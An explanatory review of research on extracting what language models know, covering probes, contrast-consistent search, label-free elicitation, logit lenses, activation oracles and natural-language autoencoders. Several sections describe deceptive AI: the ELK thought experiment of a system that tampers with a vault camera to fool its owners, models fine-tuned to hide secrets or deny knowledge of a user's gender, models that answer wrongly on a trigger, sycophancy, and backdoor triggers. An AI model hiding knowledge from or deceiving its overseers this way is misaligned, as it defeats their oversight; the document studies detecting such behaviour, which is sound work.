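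Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they didn't write intermediate steps first. Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model hadn't encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. Recall didn't keep up with encoding, and Gemma models had encoded up to 40% of the facts without being able to recall them directly.

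Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even if it had no special difficulty with recall. The real tests aren't independent, and rewording a question made no significant difference, so the effect should be smaller in practice. The extra reverse questions can't explain the whole gap either, because GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded even when the questions ran in the same direction as the text.

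The encoding tests rely on completions, and they show that the model can produce nearly all these facts if the prompt resembles the text in which it learned them. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may need only the right prompt. If they are right, even when a probe recovers a fact that one wording of a question doesn't, another wording might still elicit it.

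But a hundred words about a band can also help a model guess which club it played at. Calderon and colleagues left out facts that looked guessable from the passage, and they measured encoding with thinking turned off to limit inference. Some correct guesses probably remain, in which case the figures somewhat overstate how many facts the models stored.

The gap between storing a fact and recalling it is widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

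Models designed to think before they answer closed much of the gap, recovering 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but didn't know directly. They recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, so reasoning towards a plausible guess can't account for most of the improvement. Their answers to the same question also became more consistent, so thinking doesn't help mainly by producing more varied attempts. Calderon and colleagues think that thinking helps the model retrieve what it has stored. Even with thinking, the frontier models failed on 11% to 12% of the facts.

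### The reversal curse

"The Reversal Curse" (Berglund et al., 2024) showed that a model may recall a fact in one direction but not in the other. For example, it may know that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

Calderon and colleagues argue that when a model can answer a question but not its reverse, the problem is recall, rather than the fact being stored in one direction only. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on questions in the original direction and 74% on reversed ones. When the questions were multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. Thinking cut GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2.

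The multiple-choice results show that a model can use a fact to answer a reversed question, but it may still have stored the fact in only one direction, because the prompt includes the missing name. A model that has stored only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk can take each band on the list, retrieve where it first played, and choose the one that matches. When thinking, it can list bands from Manchester itself and check each one in a similar way. One-way storage fits the way a subject's name triggers recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J, and the one-way edits that ROME makes.

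Gekhman's probe has the same advantage, because the researchers run the network on the question and a candidate answer together. The name "Volvo Buses" can activate associations that the question alone doesn't. This probably explains part of the difference between what a model can produce and what a probe can recognise. It doesn't explain why the probe judges answers more accurately than the model itself does, since the name is also in the model's prompt when it judges an answer.

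### What post-training does to the read-out

All three models in Gekhman's main experiment had been through post-training, which might have caused the gap. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that post-training may concentrate probability on one answer, making other right answers very unlikely, or favour fluent answers over accurate ones. Running their experiment on the base models would help test this.

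*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) made such a comparison for other judgements, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. One test used negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes on every base model separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but the answers of some models didn't. Converted to AUROC, the answers of the base model Apertus scored about 0.27, well below chance, and those of the base model OLMo 2 scored about 0.71. After the first stage of post-training, the two models' answers scored 1.00 and 0.99.

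Laubrock found a clue to the cause by applying a probe trained on plain statements to the negated ones in the two base models. The probe tended to get them backwards. It seemed to track whether the city and the country belong together, and to ignore the "not". Moving a cut-off can't correct a reversed ranking, so this failure differs from the one Villuri and colleagues found.

To find out what post-training had changed, Laubrock copied activations from the post-trained version of a model into the base version. In Apertus, copying them at the statement's words transferred at most 23% of the improvement. Copying them at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, transferred 96% by layer 10. Post-training had apparently left most of the statement's representation in place and changed how the model used it. But in OLMo 2, copying activations at the statement's words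 transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so post-training had changed the representation in that model.

Post-training can also make a model's answers reflect less of the information in its activations. When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the post-trained model ranked the texts less accurately than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, even though probes could still tell the texts apart. Probes trained on one version's activations at the words of the text also worked nearly as well on the other version. But simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did, so the probes found no information about authorship that someone couldn't get from the text itself.

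Neither test requires a model to recall an obscure fact. Laubrock came closer with true and false statements about a range of subjects. The base OLMo 2's answers had an AUROC of about 0.90, and its probe had 0.94. Post-training barely changed the answers. The gap between the answers and the probe leaves much less room for hidden facts than Gekhman's 40%, perhaps because the false statements were easier to reject than the wrong answers Gekhman and colleagues used, which came mostly from the model's own mistakes.

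### Telling hidden from badly asked

Suppose a probe ranks Volvo Buses first while the model keeps answering BMW. The simplest test is to try other prompts, such as giving the model the start of an article about the B58, asking the question in the other direction, showing it solved examples or letting it reason before answering. If the right answer then appears, the earlier question was a bad one. The prompts mustn't give the answer away, which researchers could check by trying them on a similar model trained without any text about the bus.

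If none of the prompts works, the next step is to train a classifier on the model's output scores from all of them, using the same marked answers as the probe. If the classifier matched the probe, the apparent hidden knowledge would have come from the training rather than from access to the activations.

Another control is to probe a different model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes such a design, which uses a model's own activations, and separately those of other models, to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. If another model's activations worked equally well for the B58 question, the probe might be detecting something general, such as which answers sound plausible. But the other model might also know the fact, so this control works best with facts that few models have learned.

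A causal test like Xun's would show whether the model can use what the probe finds. If pushing the activations along the probe's direction shifts the model's output from BMW toward Volvo Buses no more than random pushes do, the probe may be combining information that the network never combines.

The Gemma 3 models would suit these tests because their weights are open and Calderon and colleagues have already measured which facts they encode and recall. If the eliciting view is right, the models should be able to complete most of the facts for which a probe beats the outputs when given the original context. If the reading view is right, there should be a substantial share of these facts that no prompt brings out. Nobody can try every prompt, so such a result would always be provisional, but after a serious search it would be much better evidence for the reading view than a gap measured with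 one wording.

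## Whether true answers can be found when nobody can check them

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions for which they already had the answers. Most probes need labels like these, so they work best on subjects people already understand. But people would most like to extract knowledge they don't have, such as a formula for a drug's side effects that a network might learn from patients' posts. Nobody can label a thousand examples of that as right or wrong. Researchers can instead train a probe on easier questions and hope it works on harder ones, or look for true answers without labels.

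### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. The system contains a predictor, which takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to good ones.

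Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. The predictor probably couldn't predict such a video correctly without representing the tampering, so it would contain facts that people need but that its output leaves out. If the owners installed more cameras, the system would search for plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues wanted to get the facts out of the predictor instead.

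To do this, developers could add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. But two very different kinds of reporter would answer correctly on all of these scenes. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

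Both reporters have the same loss on the training scenes, because people judge those scenes correctly. They differ only when a plan fools people, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people misjudge 5 of 1,000 training scenes, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 995.

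This argument concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work however the predictor reasoned, so to reject a method they only had to show that it could produce a human simulator. They still found it plausible that training would produce a direct translator, since the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene. Similarly, a language model could answer medical questions with what it has learned or with what a doctor would believe.

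### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that tries to identify true statements without labels by using the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

The researchers first turn each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and the other in "No" (x⁻). They run the model on both texts and record an activation for each, usually at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the different final words. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They hope the remaining difference mostly reflects which text is true.

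A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Since there are no labels to fit, training looks for the probe that minimises the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises the smaller probability, which favours answers close to 0 and 1. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.1, the first term is 0 and the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25. If both are 0.9, the probe rates "cats are mammals" and its negation as probably true, and the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

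The loss is also 0.01 if p(x⁺) = 0.1 and p(x⁻) = 0.9, so a probe that swaps true and false has the same loss. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which means they used the labels to choose which way to read the probe. They also suggested a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and".

CCS was tested on ten sets of questions on subjects such as the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles and common sense. Averaged over five models, it got 71.2% right. The models' own output probabilities, adjusted so that each model chose the two answers equally often, got 67.2%. Guessing would get about 50%, and a probe trained on labels got 83.7%. Compared with the adjusted probabilities, CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5, a model from Google, but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa.

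Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions answered wrongly. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS got 83.8% on the same prompts, slightly more than before. Starting with correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused UnifiedQA, rather than making it imitate wrong answers while still representing the right ones.

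A simpler method that ignores consistency did nearly as well, getting 70.1% right. It takes the difference between the two activations for each question and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the first principal component. So most of the success seems to come from comparing the two texts, and very little from requiring consistency.

### A probe for anything

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without detecting truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h always gives one probability of 1 and one of 0. Its loss is therefore 0, lower than the 0.01 in the example about cats, although it detects only whether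 the number of letters is even.

They also showed that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss formula, you can make any CCS probe give whatever answers you like without changing its loss, by replacing p with 1 − p on each question where you want the opposite answer.

These proofs don't show that CCS will find such a probe in practice. A linear probe can only use directions that exist in the activations, and there is probably no direction for having an even number of letters. The probe CCS finds depends on which features the network represents most prominently, and truth might be one of them.

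To test this, Farquhar and colleagues used CCS on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, much as Hewitt and Liang had given words random tags. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs CCS perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

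In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS and two simpler methods learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles the human simulator, but as Farquhar and colleagues pointed out, each text contained Alice's answer and then a final answer, so the probes may only have detected whether the two words matched.

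Another experiment left out Alice's final opinion. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic and always mislabeling the ones about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes also mislabeled texts about companies but did well on the other topics. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. The simpler methods still mostly gave the right topic.

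A probe trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the right answers were in the activations, but nothing in the label-free methods favored them. Burns had suggested that only a few features behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this, because representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic wouldn't necessarily help.

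*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a more practical fix, which is to group similar pairs of activations and subtract each group's average from the pairs in it. If the banana prompts form one group and the shed prompts another, this removes the difference between the two groups. The fix should work less well on beliefs that don't divide the prompts into obvious groups.

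### Whether truth has one direction

If a network represents the truth of every statement along the same direction, researchers could find that direction with easy statements and use it on hard ones. Marks and Tegmark made a case for this linear structure in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using sets of true and false statements. That same year, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, and that CCS sometimes found features unrelated to truth. They argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has found the truth.

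Whether a probe works on negated statements can depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on the simplest factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds. The network may process the "not" only after the early layers, which would fit what Laubrock found in two base models. Testing only plain statements would not have revealed the early probes' failure on negation.

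*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) covers a wider range, including definitions, logic, ethics and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind of truth mostly worked on the others but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lies further from those of other falsehoods. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so some directions seem to be general. But finding those directions required labelled examples of sycophancy, the case that most resembles a human simulator, and people can't provide such labels if they believe the flattering answer.

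Researchers also usually don't know whether the model has the right answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) deals with this by studying models trained to make mistakes when a certain name appears in the prompt. These models still answer correctly without the name, so they clearly have the knowledge. Their activations carried the right answers even when the name made their outputs wrong. This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth while giving a false answer, but weaker evidence about mistakes a model learned in pre-training. Training a competent model to make mistakes on cue may leave its original computation in place and add a step that changes the answer, whereas a model that has always repeated a myth may never compute the truth.

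Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, report an average accuracy of 84.7% across TruthfulQA, models of this kind and their own set of deceptive scenarios, compared with 78.5% for CCS. Their method uses sparse autoencoders to find directions that distinguish the right answer from wrong ones. It keeps those that make the right answer more likely and pushes the model's activations along them. Finding and selecting the directions both rely on the right answer, so the procedure they describe won't work on a question nobody can answer.

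The paper's numbers also have problems. The six accuracies it lists for each method average 83.4% and 74.0%. It describes a fall in false positives from 28.4% to 12.7% as a 34% reduction, when it is 55%. It also credits CCS to the wrong paper. The results are weak evidence until they are replicated.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, returned to using the model's outputs. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. For each example, the base model is given the other examples with their labels and assigns a probability to that example's own label. The sum of the logs of these probabilities is the set's mutual predictability. If there are four examples and each label gets a probability of 0.9, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42.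 If each gets 0.6, the sum is about −2.04, so the first set scores higher.

Labelling everything "true" would also be predictable. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true. The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels.

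Unlike CCS, ICM has a way to tell true from false, because it uses the words "True" and "False", and the model has learned from ordinary text what sort of statement each word goes with.

Wen and colleagues compared fine-tuning on ICM's labels with fine-tuning on other labels, using Llama 3 base models.

| Task | Reference labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | ICM's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
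| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which post did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

The first three tasks used the correct answers as reference labels, and the last used one person's judgements. Judging whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post comes closest to the case in which people can't provide labels. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, but the bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the results.

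ICM did no better than chance on a task where the right choice was always the poem that mentioned the sun. This failure was expected because nothing in the prompt revealed the preference, but it shows that ICM can only find concepts that are already salient to the model. Anthropic, the AI company where many of the researchers worked, also notes that ICM can't handle long inputs because it has to fit many labelled examples into the prompt.

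*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces the supervision in such methods to pre-training. The methods favour sets of answers that are jointly likely under the pretrained model. True answers often are, but so are answers that belong to a widespread and consistent mistake. The result on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, is encouraging on this point. But people have debunked many of those misconceptions in writing, and the benchmark had been public since 2021, so Llama 3 may have seen the answers in training. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether it had.

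"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also tests ICM on data that was certainly not in the pre-training text. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on ICM's labels scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels, though lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic model did the scoring, so the result shows agreement with the company's standards for a good answer rather than access to facts nobody could check.

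ICM's elaborate search may not be necessary. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler label-free methods on the same tasks. One of these, bootstrapping, has the model label some examples, puts those labels in the prompt and repeats the process. According to *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), bootstrapped labels are about as accurate as ICM's and take much less compute to produce. Wen and colleagues attributed ICM's success mainly to mutual predictability, but someone replicating the work said in a forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that consistency seemed to matter much more.

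### Harder tests

Canavan and colleagues argued that the usual data sets make these methods look better than they are. Those data sets contain no feature more prominent than truth, have about as many true statements as false ones, and include only questions the model can answer. They built data sets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, bootstrapping and several other methods on Llama 3.1, but did not test ICM.

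Randomly adding a character's agreement to maths solutions, much as Farquhar and colleagues had added Alice's opinion, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but almost every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The researchers also tried the cluster normalisation from 2024 in smaller experiments, and it didn't change their conclusions.

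The next test was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones when the unlabelled training data contained 1% malicious commands or none, as it might in practice. The best result came from a probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger, taken from Marks and Tegmark. On the model with 70 billion weights, it had an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75. On the model with 8 billion weights, its AUROC was only 0.67. The larger model's transfer from number comparisons to malicious commands is some of the better evidence for a general truth direction in larger models.

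But people could check both the numbers and the commands, so a human simulator could have passed this test too. The same kind of probe also followed political leaning in the test on political statements. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, the label-free methods and this probe were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Combining methods helped in some cases but didn't reliably solve any of the three problems.

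*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model to produce answers for evaluators of varying quality, then asking it for the answer that would satisfy an ideal one. This might bring out knowledge that ordinary training hides. But the model has to extrapolate from the evaluators it saw in training, and it could instead give the answer people imagine an ideal evaluator would believe.

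Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods can fail without anyone noticing. A method that finds a popular belief instead of the truth may still give confident, consistent answers, and people who share the belief will see nothing wrong. Researchers could partly get around this by using questions whose answers arrive later. For instance, they could apply a method to predictions about drug trials before the results are known, then compare the method's answers with the results and with what doctors had expected. The trials that surprised the doctors would be the most informative, because a method that only reproduces human beliefs should get those wrong.

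## Putting activations into words

A probe can only score statements that someone has already thought of. Other methods turn an activation into words, from single tokens to several paragraphs, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. But a tool that writes freely can also make things up or draw on its own knowledge, and the result looks much the same as text that reflects the activation.

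### Tokens and dictionary features

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020, is the simplest of these methods. Because all layers share the residual stream, researchers can take the output matrix W, which normally turns the final vector into token probabilities, and apply it to a vector h from a middle layer:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling the network applies before its output. The result ranks the tokens the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

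*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) applied the lens to a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to give advice suited to a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. In the paper's hand-picked examples, the lens showed strong signs of a female user at a middle layer while the model wrote that it had no such information. But the lens only ranks single tokens, so it can produce "Seattle" but not a sentence about what is in Seattle.

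A sparse autoencoder splits the activation into parts instead:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is one of the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary, and nearly all the strengths f are zero. Someone still has to work out what each direction means, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. Many features are active at once, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

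score = average strength × log(1 / share of text on which the feature is active)

A feature with strength 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. A feature with strength 2 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 2 × 9.21 = 18.4. The ranking therefore favours specific features over common ones. In their tests, lists of tokens were more useful than descriptions of features, which tended to be too broad to identify a particular secret.

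### Asking a model to read the vector

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses a language model as the reader. Researchers insert a vector from the target model into the reader while it processes a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The reader then continues the prompt as if it had computed the vector itself. This requires no training if the reader is a copy of the target. The answer can be a whole phrase, and the prompt determines what it is about.

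*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about an assistant from the assistant's activations. In the training conversations, an instruction tells the assistant how to behave, for example like a pirate. The right answers come from these instructions, so nobody has to interpret activations to produce the training data.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million examples. They kept the questions about instructions and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive. A third task was to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations, which needs no labels and works on any text. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation v, and an early layer adds v to the oracle's own vector h at that position:

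new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The added vector keeps the direction of v but has the length of h, so the oracle can handle its scale. Training took only 10 hours on one GPU for a model with 8 billion weights.

### A round trip through text

These training examples all need a known answer or a known text. Natural language autoencoders instead test whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

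1. The researchers run ordinary text through the target model and record an activation h at one layer.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target, receives h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced h, receives only the description and outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². It adjusts the reconstructor directly, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to small errors.

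They scored the result by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the score is 0.7.

Unmodified copies of the target wrote nonsense when given an activation, so training began with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting the next token. The verbaliser learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. The warm-up typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and later training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

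The verbaliser starts by imitating guesses that Opus 4.5 made from the text, without the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. The score may also favour descriptions of the input over descriptions of what the target recalls. The reconstructor starts with the target's own layers, so if a description mentions the Space Needle, the reconstructor may retrieve the link to Seattle by itself, in which case stating the link would improve the score little. Some descriptions quoted the input word for word, though most of the generated text didn't.

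The two copies could also have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also ran a causal test with a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation at the line break. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became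 the most common endings, though some of the lines were odd.

The edit may have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan. Another experiment avoided this problem. Given a prompt in which even numbers earned a reward, Opus 4.6 answered with even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than pushing the activation in a random direction. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

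The descriptions also contain false details. For the carrot couplet, the verbaliser quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Researchers can check quotations against the prompt, but not claims about what the model was planning.

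### Contents that do not readily turn into words

A verbaliser may also leave out things that the activation contains. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which contents of the residual stream a model can report. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, describes their tool, the Jacobian lens, which corrects the logit lens for what later layers do. For each layer, they estimate a matrix J that gives the average effect on the final vector of a small change at that layer. The lens then reads

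probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J is the identity matrix. It gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of all sums of a few of these directions with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues found that a quantity is more present in this space when the task requires the model to use that quantity flexibly.

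Mazaheri looked at what happens to the information when the task doesn't require it. He gave Qwen3.6-27B the same passages with different instructions. One included a table assigning a symbol to each language and asked for the symbol matching the passage's language. Another asked a yes-or-no question for which the language was irrelevant. The language's name ranked about 9 percentile points higher under the lens when the task required it. But a single linear probe could identify the language under all the instructions he tested, with 57.5% accuracy when the language was irrelevant and 80.8% when the prompt asked for it. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 9.0%.

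So information can be in the activations without being in the form most easily put into words. A description's failure to mention something is only weak evidence that the model hasn't represented it. Mazaheri measured how highly a word ranked rather than whether it belonged to the J-space, and the two were only weakly correlated (0.24). His experiment also doesn't show that any contents are impossible to describe, since languages have names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise that possibility for backdoors, where a trigger in the input changes a model's behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger even if other tools can detect it.

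### Reading the input instead of the activation

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic objection. A verbaliser that only describes the input is of little use to researchers, because they already have the input. The paper defines information as privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

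One study repeated six tests from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency or the company that makes a product. With Llama 3.1 8B, a verbaliser trained as in *LatentQA* got 64% right on average, and so did an ordinary copy of the model that received the text and the question but no activations. Patchscopes got 38%, even though it had many attempts per question and any correct one counted. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy got 68% and the verbaliser got 61%.

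A verbaliser doesn't receive the text, so it must get at least the name of the country from the activation. It can then supply the currency from its own weights. Li and colleagues showed this is possible by training another model to reconstruct the input from the target's activations. They gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 64%.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's attributes fitted their name, and the trained verbaliser got 72% of the countries right from the activations for a name. When the researchers shuffled the attributes before training the target, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones used to train the target. With invented names and invented attributes, the verbaliser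 got nothing right.

Li and colleagues then trained the verbaliser on facts about invented people and gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on those facts. It got 12% to 45% of answers right, depending on the attribute, even though the activations should have held no information about the attributes. But each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing from the list would be right at least 10% of the time. The failure on shuffled attributes is therefore clearer evidence that a verbaliser can answer from its own training instead of the target model's knowledge.

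### Words that never appear in the text

To answer this objection, a test needs knowledge that the target has, the verbaliser lacks, and the text doesn't reveal. Secret-word models nearly meet these conditions. Before Cywiński and colleagues' study, some of the same researchers introduced a version in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025). They fine-tuned a model to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a word such as "gold" without using it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations either, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

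Cywiński and colleagues trained their Taboo models on 300 such conversations mixed with at least ten times as much unrelated chat. In an earlier draft they left out the chat, which made the secrets unrealistically easy to read from the activations. They also used the gender model and one that follows Base64-encoded instructions without revealing them. A smaller language model then had to guess each secret.

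Tokens from the logit lens and features from sparse autoencoders usually helped it guess the secrets. The same read-outs from the original model, which hadn't learned the secrets, generally didn't help, so the useful information came from fine-tuning. The exception was Base64, which the original model could already partly decode.

Completions often worked better than the read-outs, though. When the researchers started the model's reply with words like "My secret is" and let it continue, they recovered the gender and the encoded instructions more than 90% of the time. The read-outs did worse partly because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations. The eliciting view would predict this result, since the right prompt recovered most of what the read-outs found and more. The Taboo word was harder to elicit because training had strongly suppressed that English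 word.

Karvonen and colleagues' oracle recovered the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the activations. It scored 59% on the encoded instructions, where the best such method scored 52%. It matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports a larger version of the Taboo test. The oracle received activations from the last ten tokens of a prompt such as "Hint me", before the target had written any hints. Twenty target models each hid a different word but received the same prompts, so neither the prompt nor the oracle's own knowledge could identify the word. Without the activations, an oracle could be right only one time in 20.

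| Oracle | Right when writing freely (%) | Right when choosing from 20 words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.3 | 55.0 |

All four oracles did much better than chance, so they were using the activations to read information stored in the target's weights. This answers the objection for these models, but the earlier tests are still open to it.

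Most wrong answers were words like "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right answer. Scoring a list of candidates removes this competition, but someone has to supply the right answer first, as with Gekhman and colleagues' probe.

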